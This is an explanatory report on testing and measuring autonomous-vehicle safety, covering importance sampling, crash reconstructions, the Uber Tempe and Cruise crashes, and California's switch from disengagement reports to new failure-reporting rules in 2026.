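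*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from real videos of rare events, shot with one front camera, and used a generative model to add five side and rear views. Parts of those views show areas that no camera had filmed. A driving model's collision rate in simulated rare events fell from 58.8% to 11.1% after further training on 10,000 randomly chosen drives. Adding rare events to the training data reduced it to zero, and the synthesised views did as well on this measure as real multi-camera footage. This is promising, but the test took place in a simulator, and the percentages are consistent with only about 18 scenes, in which case the drop from 11.1% to zero means two fewer collisions.

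### Tests on a private track

A closed-course test uses a real car, so nobody has to model its tyres, brakes or sensors. Staff set up an event, often with a motorised dummy in place of a person, and measure whether the car stops in time and, if not, its speed at impact. The result is hard to dispute, but it covers only one version of the event. Each run takes staff time, a dummy behaves only roughly like a person, and nobody can safely stage dense traffic full of reckless drivers. Closed-course tests are therefore most useful for checking a simulation in a few situations. For example, if the real car stops in 20 metres and the simulated one stops in 15, the simulator needs correcting.

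### Importance sampling

Dangerous events are very rare in realistic simulated traffic, just as they are in real traffic. Importance sampling addresses this problem by making them much more common in the simulation and then giving each resulting crash less weight.

Let x stand for everything that happens in one simulated trip. P(x) is the probability of that trip in realistic traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the more dangerous test traffic. After n test trips, the estimate is

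crash probability per trip ≈ (1/n) × sum over all crashes of P(x)/q(x)

Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, that the car under test crashes in 1% of those cases, and that it never crashes otherwise. Its true crash probability is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one per million trips. In realistic traffic, the tester would need 100 million simulated trips to see about 100 crashes. If the simulator instead produces a dangerous cut-in on half of all trips, 20,000 trips contain about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight equal to the ratio of the two cut-in rates, 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is again one per million, but it takes one five-thousandth as many simulated trips.

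The estimate is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero for every trip that could occur in realistic traffic and end in a crash. A careful programmer can guarantee this within the simulator. But P(x) is the traffic model's probability, and the model may assign zero probability to things that happen on real roads. Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry ahead of the car on one real trip in 50,000, and the car hits it and crashes half the time. These crashes add ten per million trips, which brings the true total to 11 per million. If the model contains no mattresses, the simulation's estimate will still be one per million, with a narrow margin of error. Simulating more trips will narrow the margin but won't move the estimate closer to 11.

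Wrong frequencies cause a milder version of the same error. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common on the road as in the model, every weight, and therefore the estimate, is half what it should be.

Weighting is also difficult in practice because a trip's weight is the product of the ratios at every time step, so small changes multiply. If the test traffic makes each of 100 steps 10% less likely than in reality, the trip's weight is nearly 38,000, and a single crash on such a trip can outweigh all the others. Liu and Feng note that the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and that this limited most earlier methods to simple scenes with few vehicles.

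### Dense reinforcement learning and the TeraSim estimate

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to apply importance sampling to longer drives. In its simulations, nearly all vehicles behave normally nearly all the time, so most of the probability ratios that are multiplied together equal 1. A neural network determines when to raise the probability that one selected vehicle does something dangerous, such as cutting in.

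The curse of rarity makes that network hard to train, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and adds only noise. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments in which no crash was close and joined the rest together. In one training task, this discarded 99.3% of the time steps. They call the method dense reinforcement learning because the remaining data is dense with useful information.

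Feng and colleagues tested a simulated car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in normal traffic and about once in 312 in the network's traffic. After weighting, the rate of each type of crash agreed with the rate in normal traffic, within the precision of the tests. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100. A simulator that causes more crashes does not always measure the crash rate better. An alternative way of training the network produced many more crashes but underestimated the crash rate.

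A real Lincoln saloon running Autoware then drove among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in normal traffic on each, about 100,000 times as many. Because the other vehicles were virtual, these trials tested the car's decisions and control more than its ability to detect its surroundings.

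This is a large gain in efficiency, but only for the risks in the model. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the movements of other vehicles and the road layout. They mention weather as a possible extension, and their framework has separate categories for road signs and temporary changes such as roadworks.

TeraSim uses the same technique with a wider range of dangers, and Sun and colleagues used it to estimate a crash rate for Autoware's planning software. They gave the software the correct positions of all nearby objects and the state of the traffic lights, so perception errors couldn't cause crashes. After about 6,000 simulated drives and 936 hours of running time, the estimate was 0.00416 crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. That is about 2,000 times their figure for an average human driver.

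The result is strong evidence of weaknesses in that planner, and perfect perception makes them easier to locate. But the result doesn't reliably indicate how often Autoware would crash on a real road. Real perception would probably raise the crash rate, though the estimate also depends on how often simulated drivers cut in and how well they recover, and Sun and colleagues give no margin of error. The estimate includes crashes that another driver mainly caused. Their crash rate for human drivers is also close to the rate of *reported* crashes, whereas a simulator can record even minor collisions. These problems could change the ratio considerably, but they would have to be enormous to eliminate a 2,000-fold gap. The estimate doesn't apply to commercial robotaxis, which run different software.

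### Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes

Testers can reconstruct real crashes instead of inventing dangerous situations. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes simulations of 72 fatal crashes on roads southeast of Phoenix where its cars operated. Many of the crashes involved two vehicles, so Waymo put its software in the place of the driver who started the crash and, in separate runs, the driver who had to respond, for a total of 91 simulations.

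Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) report in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* that Waymo's software avoided every fatal collision, without any urgent manoeuvre, when it replaced the driver who started the crash. When it replaced the responding driver, it prevented 82% of the collisions and reduced the severity of the others, except where another vehicle struck it from behind.

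Software that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights won't start most of the crashes that reckless or impaired drivers start. Avoiding a crash that someone else starts is harder, and the software's success rate at this means little until we know what a good human driver would have done in the same position.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared Waymo's software in simulation with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is always watching the danger, which is better than many real drivers manage. Until a conflict began, the model drove exactly as Waymo's software had, so the comparison isolates the last-moment response. Over 16 conflicts, Waymo's software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the human model removed 84%, so the software left less than half as much risk. The software also did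 better than the model in every simulated event.

This is good evidence that Waymo's software responds well to dangerous driving by others, and road testing could hardly have provided it at the time. But sixteen conflicts from one area are a small sample, all of the researchers worked for Waymo, and any reconstruction depends on estimates of how the original vehicles moved. Because the crashes came from a list of human failures, they also leave out errors that driverless cars can make and human drivers don't, such as losing track of a pedestrian after reclassifying her as a different kind of object.

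### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo SUV with a safety driver at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted |
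|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Travelling along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
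| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, collision imminent |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it kept treating her as something that had just appeared. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB links this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

When the software finally predicted a collision, it did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency stop so that it could check for a false alarm or the safety driver could take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, not to soften it. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked up about a second before impact. The car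 hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with that braking system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a steady walking pace, so these results are probably optimistic. The British research centre Thatcham recreated the crash on a track, using the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, which supports Volvo's general conclusion, though not its exact numbers.

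### Four ways to miss a failure

A test programme can miss a failure because nobody imagined the situation, but Uber knew about jaywalking pedestrians before the Tempe crash. It taught its safety drivers about them on a closed course with motorised dummies, and the drivers told the NTSB that they met such pedestrians on the road. Uber's fleet had also driven the route about 50,000 times. More miles or a more inventive simulator would have added little to what the company's staff already knew.

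The record better fits a situation that people had imagined but given too little weight. Uber prepared its drivers for jaywalkers, but its software could not assign jaywalking as a pedestrian's goal. Importance sampling doesn't correct this kind of mistake, because if a traffic model treats crossings away from crosswalks as almost impossible, each simulated crash involving one gets almost no weight.

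A company may also test the right situation in a simulation that models it inaccurately. Uber's software could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block, but only if it had continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. A simulator that gave the software a perfect list of objects would always have met that condition, so the software might well have passed. The fatal problem was that the software kept changing its classification, which happens only with realistic sensor data. TeraSim's test of Autoware also used perfect perception, so it would have missed this problem too.

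A test can also have the wrong pass criterion. Uber delayed emergency braking because it worried about false alarms and needless violent manoeuvres. A test that counted every unnecessary hard stop as a failure would have favoured this design. A test based only on whether a crash was avoidable would have given no credit for braking from 40 mph to 20. Ghosh and colleagues measured the effect of changing a criterion. In their strict scoring, a car had to stay in the lanes that the human driver had used to get through the roadworks, and the best planner broke this rule in 17.8% of scenes. When they counted every mapped lane as drivable, including lanes outside the temporary route, its failure rate fell to 1.2%, even though its driving was no better.

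Outsiders can rarely tell which of these mistakes a company has made. The NTSB had access to Uber's data and staff, but in its account of the software it explained how the software handled pedestrians and left out which simulations Uber had run before the crash. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, and the car recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. But by then its engineers knew exactly what the software had to handle, so the result shows that they had fixed a known fault and is little evidence of how they would have dealt with an unknown one.

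Even less is public about current fleets. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies on finding or generating rare driving situations and observes that the leading companies keep much of their methodology secret for competitive reasons. Waymo reports billions of simulated miles, but that total doesn't show whether the simulations included a freeway with half its lanes coned off, how accurately the cones were simulated or what counted as a pass. After a failure on the road, a company can truthfully say that it had simulated similar scenes, but outsiders can't judge how useful those simulations were without the scenes, the pass criteria and the results from before the failure.

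## Disengagement reports: what they counted and why California dropped them

Companies keep most of their simulation results private, but for more than a decade California required every company testing on its roads to give the DMV its yearly test mileage and the number of times its cars had switched from automated to manual driving for safety reasons (called "disengagements"). Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. The DMV ended these reports in April 2026 because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

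### What companies had to report

The reports began in 2014. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a rule in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to count a switch out of automated driving when a failure of the technology was detected or when safety required the test driver to take manual control immediately. If the car had no driver, the company had to count any shutdown required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. Companies did not have to count a driver taking over to park at the end of a shift.

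Each entry recorded the type of road, whether the car had a driver, and who or what ended automated driving (the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). The company also had to explain the cause in language a non-technical reader could follow, including any part played by weather, roadworks or a collision. Separately, it listed how many miles each car drove in automated mode each month. The reporting year ran from 1 December to 30 November.

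The reporting rule left out a lot of driving. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies did not have to report disengagements on private roads, in other states, in simulation, in any system below Level 3, or in cars operating under a deployment permit.

That last exemption mattered more as Waymo grew. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state from the start of 2023 to September 2025. Over roughly the same period, all companies combined reported fewer than 25 million test miles, according to the DMV's annual totals, so most of Waymo's driving must have been exempt.

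Even within testing, a growing share of miles was driven without a safety driver at the wheel to take over. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reported 552,895 such miles in the year to November 2024. The following year there were about 4.2 million, nearly half of all test miles.

### Miles per disengagement

The usual score is automated test miles divided by disengagements. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reports that in the 2020 reporting year, Waymo drove 628,839 test miles in California with 21 disengagements, or 29,945 miles per disengagement. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, drove 770,049 miles with 27 disengagements, or 28,520 miles per disengagement.

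The last reports, which the DMV published in February 2026, cover the year to November 2025. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, compiles the figures for three companies.

| Company | Miles per disengagement, 2019 | 2020 | 2025 | Test miles, 2025 | Disengagements, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13,219 | 29,945 | 19,234 | 3,346,708 | 174 |
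| Cruise | 12,221 | 28,520 | – | – | – |
| Zoox | 1,596 | 1,627 | 60,682 | 1,213,646 | 20 |
| Nuro | 2,022 | 5,034 | 646 | 157,561 | 244 |

In 2020, Cruise and Waymo reported miles per disengagement within 5% of each other, a gap far too small to be meaningful with so few events. If disengagements happen independently and at a constant rate, Waymo's 21 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of about 19,600 to 48,400 miles. For Cruise's 27, the range is about 19,600 to 43,300. AutoX, a Chinese company, came third with 20,367 miles per disengagement, but it had only two disengagements, so its true average could have been under 6,000 miles or over 160,000.

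Three years later Cruise lost its permit to operate without a driver, while Waymo kept expanding. Nothing in the 2020 ranking indicated that this would happen. The ranking may still have been accurate when it came out, because both companies changed their software many times in between.

Waymo's score was about a third lower in 2025 than in 2020, even though by 2025 the company was carrying more than a million passengers a month in California. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, scored three times as high as Waymo. This is probably because Waymo's established service had moved to its deployment permit, leaving the test miles for vehicles, places and software that weren't ready yet. In 2021, Waymo had already argued that the rate in any one year "simply can't be predictive of real world performance", because its testing covered different vehicles, software platforms, environments and objectives.

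Nuro's score fell from 2,044 to 646 in the final year. Consumer Watchdog took this as evidence that Nuro's technology was not ready for the robotaxi service it was planning with Uber. The group may be right, but Nuro had previously been known for delivery vehicles, and a company that moves to a new kind of vehicle or to harder streets should expect more disengagements. The reports can't distinguish between these explanations. The DMV said that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

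### Why the score was a poor measure of safety

Companies had to decide for themselves which takeovers to report, based on whether safety had required the driver to act. That meant working out what would have happened if the driver hadn't acted. They could rerun the moment in simulation, but the result depended on how the simulated traffic behaved. Cruise's announcement of its 2020 results referred throughout to "reportable" disengagements, of which it had none in the last three months of the year. Toyota reported 1,215 disengagements in 2,875 miles that same year, or one every 2.4 miles, which is more than 12,000 times Waymo's rate. It's hard to believe that the two companies were counting the same thing, even though Toyota's cars were no doubt less mature.

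A field test in Germany gives an idea of how much the choice matters. For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) fitted a Volkswagen van with a modified version of Autoware, the open-source driving system that had done badly in simulation. They drove it for 236 kilometres over four days in September 2025 and recorded 30 disengagements, or one every 7.9 kilometres. They then used the logs to find the cause of each one.

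In six of the 30 cases, the van was driving safely and legally, and the safety driver didn't need to take over. In eight others, it had stopped safely but couldn't continue. A company that left out the six unnecessary takeovers would have reported one disengagement every 9.8 kilometres. Leaving out the eight stops as well would have raised that to 14.8 kilometres, nearly double the figure from counting all 30 cases, even though the driving was the same.

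The six needless takeovers also show how a cautious driver raises the count. Seegert and colleagues attribute them to a lack of trust in the system, but a safety driver who waits to be certain that a takeover is needed may wait too long. A company could improve its score by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which regulators shouldn't encourage. An inattentive safety driver, like the one in Uber's Tempe crash, also lowers the count until something goes badly wrong.

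Easy routes improved the score too. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 50,000 miles on freeways and every 5,000 miles in cities. If it drives 90% of its test miles on freeways, it averages 26,300 miles per disengagement. If it drives 90% in cities, it averages 5,500. Readers could not correct for this, because the reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven. WeRide went from 152 miles per disengagement in 2019 to 6,507 in 2020, with two disengagements in 13,014 miles, and outsiders could not tell whether it had greatly improved its software, changed its routes or changed what it counted.

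The count also didn't reflect severity. In two of the German van's disengagements, the link between the computer and the vehicle failed while the computer was steering, and the van nearly ran off the road. Each counts the same as a disengagement in which a van was waiting behind a parked car. A disengagement can also be dangerous in itself. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car shut down its own driving system over a harmless rounding discrepancy and crashed within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly.

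All of this makes it impossible to turn the score into a crash rate. To do that, one would need to know what share of disengagements would have ended in a crash if nobody had intervened:

crashes per mile without a driver = disengagements per mile × share that would have crashed + crashes that the driver failed to prevent

Waymo reported one disengagement per 30,000 miles in 2020, but the reports gave no way to narrow down the share of disengagements that would have become crashes. If we ignore the last term, a share of one in ten would mean a crash every 300,000 miles. That is worse than human drivers, who have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles on the figures that Kalra and Paddock used. A share of one in a thousand would mean a crash every 30 million miles, which is far safer than human drivers.

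### What the entries revealed about causes

The written descriptions were more useful than the totals. Seegert and colleagues review about a dozen earlier studies that analyzed these descriptions. Some researchers assigned each failure to a part of the driving software, and others separated technical causes from weather, road conditions and human factors. One group used the reports to study how quickly safety drivers reacted. More recent work has used machine learning and language models to sort the descriptions.

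Seegert and colleagues find that these studies roughly agree with their own results, in which perception was the most common cause and planning the second. They say precise comparison is hard because the commercial software is secret and a company's one-line description can't be checked against the code. Critics have also complained for years about inconsistent reporting and an ambiguous definition of disengagement, problems that affect counts of causes as well as miles.

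Their own test avoided the secrecy by using Autoware, whose code anyone can read. The van drove 26 times along a fixed suburban route of up to 9.9 kilometres, with city streets, a rural road, a stretch of highway and 13 traffic lights. A safety driver sat at the wheel, another person ran the software, and a remote operator could also step in.

| Cause | Disengagements | What happened |
|---|---|---|
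| Perception | 12 (40%) | Lost track of an object it had already detected (8), misread a traffic light (4) |
| Planning | 8 (26.7%) | Got stuck behind stationary vehicles in its lane (6), failed to allow for hidden traffic (2) |
| Safety driver | 6 (20%) | Took over when the van was driving safely |
| Hardware | 3 (10%) | Lost the connection between software and vehicle |
| Localisation | 1 (3.3%) | Position estimate drifted by about two metres on the highway |

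The lost objects are the most worrying entry. In one case, the software lost track of a bus standing ahead of the van, and the planner began to accelerate toward it. Uber's software had a related weakness in the Tempe crash.

The van got past 312 of 316 traffic lights without a takeover. That 98.7% success rate would be respectable in many uses of machine learning, but on this route it meant a takeover at a light on about one ride in six. In three of the four errors, the software classified a red light as green or off.

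Parked cars, buses and traffic lights are common, so a system that fails every few kilometres will mostly fail in situations like these. Seegert and colleagues say that fixing the blocked-lane problem would take a better sense of context, since the software couldn't tell a parked car from a queue at a light. A person tells them apart by hazard lights, brake lights or a courier with a parcel. Disengagements are most useful as a list of repairs for engineers whose system still fails often. A mature system that disengages every 20,000 miles produces a much shorter list, which will include hardly any of the situations that occur once in 100 million miles.

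The percentages are also rough because they rest on 30 events, and perception's true share could be from about 23% to 59%. All six blocked-lane cases happened on the last stretch of the route, so a different final street might have changed the ranking. An expert annotator rated severity by reviewing the recorded data, and Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

### The 2026 rule

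The California DMV proposed its new regulations in April 2025 and revised them in December after public comment. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that commenters wanted to replace disengagement reports because of "overreporting" of routine takeovers unrelated to safety. The DMV agreed, and the final regulations took effect on 28 April 2026.

Instead of disengagements, companies testing with a safety driver must now report every case in which the driver took over in response to a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The malfunction, officially called a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", can be in that system or elsewhere in the vehicle.

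| | Disengagement | System failure |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered a report | The technology failed, or safety required the driver to take over at once | A malfunction stopped the system from driving reliably, and the driver took over because of it |
| Role of simulation | Not mentioned | The company must report the failure whatever simulations predict |
| Location | Type of road | Coordinates to within about 11 metres, with date and time |
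| Frequency | Once a year | Monthly in testing |
| Test cars with no driver | Covered | Not covered |

The clause on simulation is a clear improvement because companies can no longer omit an event on the grounds that a simulated rerun suggested the car would have handled it.

The text of the old rule required companies to report only failures and takeovers needed for safety. The California DMV says it required them to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Companies that reported routine takeovers were going beyond the rule, so the DMV seems to have exaggerated the difference between the old and new rules.

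The new definition could also leave out the events that matter most for the long tail. Suppose a car treats Koopman's road worker, who is holding a stop sign, as a pedestrian and starts to drive off, so the safety driver brakes. This was plainly a disengagement under the old rule, because safety required it, but under the new one the company has to decide whether there was a malfunction. Every sensor worked and the software ran as written, but it misinterpreted the scene. A company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned, or the DMV could insist that a system that misreads a road worker is not driving reliably. The DMV's text gives some support to the stricter reading, because it says that failures include "degraded" performance and lists construction and the actions of other road users among the possible causes. Until the DMV rules on a real case, companies will again have to decide for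 themselves.

Other reports cover events that disengagement reports left out. The most important of these events is a vehicle immobilisation, when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it away, in person or remotely. The company must state how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. The requirement applies to paid service as well as testing. Until now, according to the California State Assembly, the DMV learned of these incidents only through social media and the news.

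The definition is still fairly narrow. It would not count a stop if the car eventually carried on without anyone coming to drive it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and many of them seem to have carried on in this way.

Companies must also report hard braking by test cars, with or without a safety driver. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The company must name the object that caused the braking or choose "no recognized object", so the data could reveal cars that brake for nothing. But the rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which excludes many city streets. Companies must also report their mileage, and the DMV now requires crash reports in the federal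 format for both testing and paid service. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

The gaps are wider for robotaxis in paid service. The California DMV's deployment rules require companies to report system failures only when a person in the car had to take over, which doesn't happen in a Level 4 car with nobody at the wheel. Companies also stop filing hard-braking reports when testing ends. If a robotaxi drives into a coned-off lane, hits nothing and gets out without help, the company doesn't have to report it routinely unless a police officer saw it and wrote a notice. The DMV can ask about the incident only if it has heard about it.

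### Whether the public lost information

Consumer Watchdog had defended the old reports for years. Automotive Testing Technology International reported in 2018 that the group said they gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology". The information was poor, but every year the reports named each company, stated its mileage and described what had gone wrong. A newspaper or campaign group could use them without the company's help. Crowe repeated the industry's objections to the measure but still called it the best information available in the absence of a standard test. Ending the reports also broke a series that went back more than ten years, and nobody can convert the old counts into the new ones.

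Publishing a flawed number can also do harm. The ranking made companies with easy routes or narrow definitions look better, and it could lead readers to treat Cruise and Waymo as equals on the basis of 48 events. The new data should be more frequent and more precise, and the state now requires regular reports of stranded cars in paid service for the first time. If the DMV publishes the data in full, the public will probably be better informed about stuck cars and hard braking than before. But it may know less about near misses with a safety driver on board, where the old descriptions were most useful.

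The old rule required companies to send their reports to the DMV but didn't require the DMV to publish them, though it chose to. The reporting sections of the new rule have the same weakness. A 2024 bill, the California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, would have required the DMV to publish all the reports it received under the bill in an open electronic format. One version of the bill would also have extended disengagement reports to paid service.

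According to the California DMV's memo to manufacturers, *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting was to begin on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The DMV should have several months of data by now, but the memo sets no date for releasing it, and it isn't clear that any is public yet.

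## The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise and Waymo had almost equal disengagement scores in 2020, but those scores didn't measure what a driverless car would do after hitting someone. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, in central San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

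Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise (2024) commissioned and later published. The engineering consultancy Exponent studied the car's data and software, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel studied what Cruise told regulators. Cruise redacted large parts of Exponent's report. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines from both reports and judged the car more harshly than Exponent had. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

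### The sequence of events

The two vehicles had waited side by side at a red light, the Cruise car in the kerb lane and the Nissan to its left. After the light turned green, the woman started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times and most of the speeds below come from Exponent. Koopman read the two earliest speeds from Exponent's graphs.

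| Seconds from the car's impact | On the street | In the software | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the Cruise car's lane | Tracks her and predicts that she will be out of the way in time | Accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 to −4.6 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but does not consider a collision between them | Moved slightly right within its lane |
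| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Predicts that neither will enter the car's path | Held its speed at about 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 to −0.8 | The Nissan carries her forward and she falls off | Loses track of her, then recognises her only intermittently | Sped up gently to 18.4 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Still has no steady track of her | Kept speeding up |
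| −0.25 | She is lying in the lane | Detects that something occupies the road ahead | Braked and steered right, from 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | Registers a side collision | Braked hard from 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops on top of her | Does not accept this as a stopping place | Moved off 0.05 seconds later |
| 1.83 to 5.8 | The car drags her | Briefly detects her legs but does not classify or track them | Reached 7.7 mph |
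| 5.8 | The left rear wheel has turned by a different amount from the others | Registers a fault in the car's motion | Began to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | | Stayed there |

### Whether the car could have avoided the first impact

Exponent attributes the first impact to the Nissan and thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But it also lists as a contributing factor that Cruise's software did not anticipate that she might end up in the Cruise car's lane.

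Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car's software had predicted paths for both of them that could meet. But it compared those paths only with the car's own planned route, so a likely collision between two other road users did not affect the plan. The Nissan then hit her in view of the Cruise car's cameras, and the Cruise car held its speed for over a second before accelerating again.

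Exponent also calculated that braking could have prevented the impact only if the software had requested it at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, which was exactly when the woman landed in the lane. The software requested braking 0.53 seconds after she landed. That is faster than the 1.1 to 1.6 seconds Exponent allows a human driver to react to an expected hazard, but the braking slowed the car by only 0.5 mph before the impact. Koopman argues that it was physically possible for the car to stop in time. If her landing was the first sign that the car needed to brake, this is true only of a system that reacts instantly, though he is right that braking somewhat earlier could have made the impact less severe.

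The answer changes if the driver or the software reacts to the Nissan's collision, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car's own. Exponent assumes that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. It concludes from this and a braking time of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds that a reasonable driver would probably still have hit her. However, a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, so the two times don't have to fit within 2.9 seconds. By Exponent's own stopping calculation, a driver in the same car had about 2.1 seconds to start braking and still avoid her. The quickest drivers in its range would have just managed that, and many of the others would have hit her at a lower speed.

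Software that braked as soon as it detected the Nissan's collision would have had ample time to avoid the impact. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to that collision.

Koopman thinks the car's behaviour was already wrong several seconds earlier. Its speed more than doubled while the woman was walking across its lane, because the software predicted with high confidence that she would be gone when it arrived. Koopman considers this acceleration inconsistent with California law, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action necessary to protect them. That is debatable, since the car moved to the right, which may count as other action. His safety argument is stronger. A person stranded in the middle of a busy road may do something sudden, such as running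 back, and a slower car has more time to respond. He thinks a safety driver might have recognised the danger and slowed down well before the impact.

He also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts the acceleration because the software predicted a clear road, as a very capable robot might, but then excuses the late braking because a human could not have done better. Companies often argue that driverless cars are safer because they have better sensors and faster reactions than people, but neither advantage helped much in this case.

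Koopman and Exponent differ on where the woman was when the car hit her. Koopman says she was at least partly on its bonnet, relying on Cruise's notes of an interview with a remote assistance worker who had watched a delayed video. Exponent examined the footage frame by frame, which is better evidence, and placed her on the road.

The Nissan's driver bears most of the responsibility for the first impact. Many attentive drivers would also have hit the woman, though a cautious one would have had a fair chance of hitting her more slowly or missing her.

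### Why the car drove on

The dragging had separate causes, in Cruise's own software and map. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, explains that a collision detection subsystem determined what the car did after a crash, based on who or what else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred, and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car was supposed to pull over out of traffic, and in others to stop and stay where it was.

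The subsystem detected the impact but got its location wrong. It inferred the location from the positions of objects that the software had been tracking with lidar just before contact. The woman was so low and close to the car that only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in the lidar sensors' view. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side collision.

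Because of that error, the software responded as it would to a side collision. A frontal collision with a person would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software chose a less drastic "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road before parking. According to Exponent, the software's failure to keep recognising the woman as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because the subsystem treated anything other than a vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person.

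Even then, the car should not have needed to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on to find another. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed still despite the mistake about the impact.

While the car was moving, several of its systems recorded signs that something was badly wrong, but the software did not combine them to conclude that a person was under the car. The anti-lock brakes activated as the left front wheel ran over the woman. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a camera on the left side throughout. About two seconds into the dragging, the traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's movement.

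The car stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which triggered a general rule for mechanical faults. Otherwise, according to Quinn Emanuel, it could have driven up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over. Exponent describes the stop as immediate, but Koopman points out that it took another three seconds. This fits Cruise's description of a fault response in which the car slows gradually.

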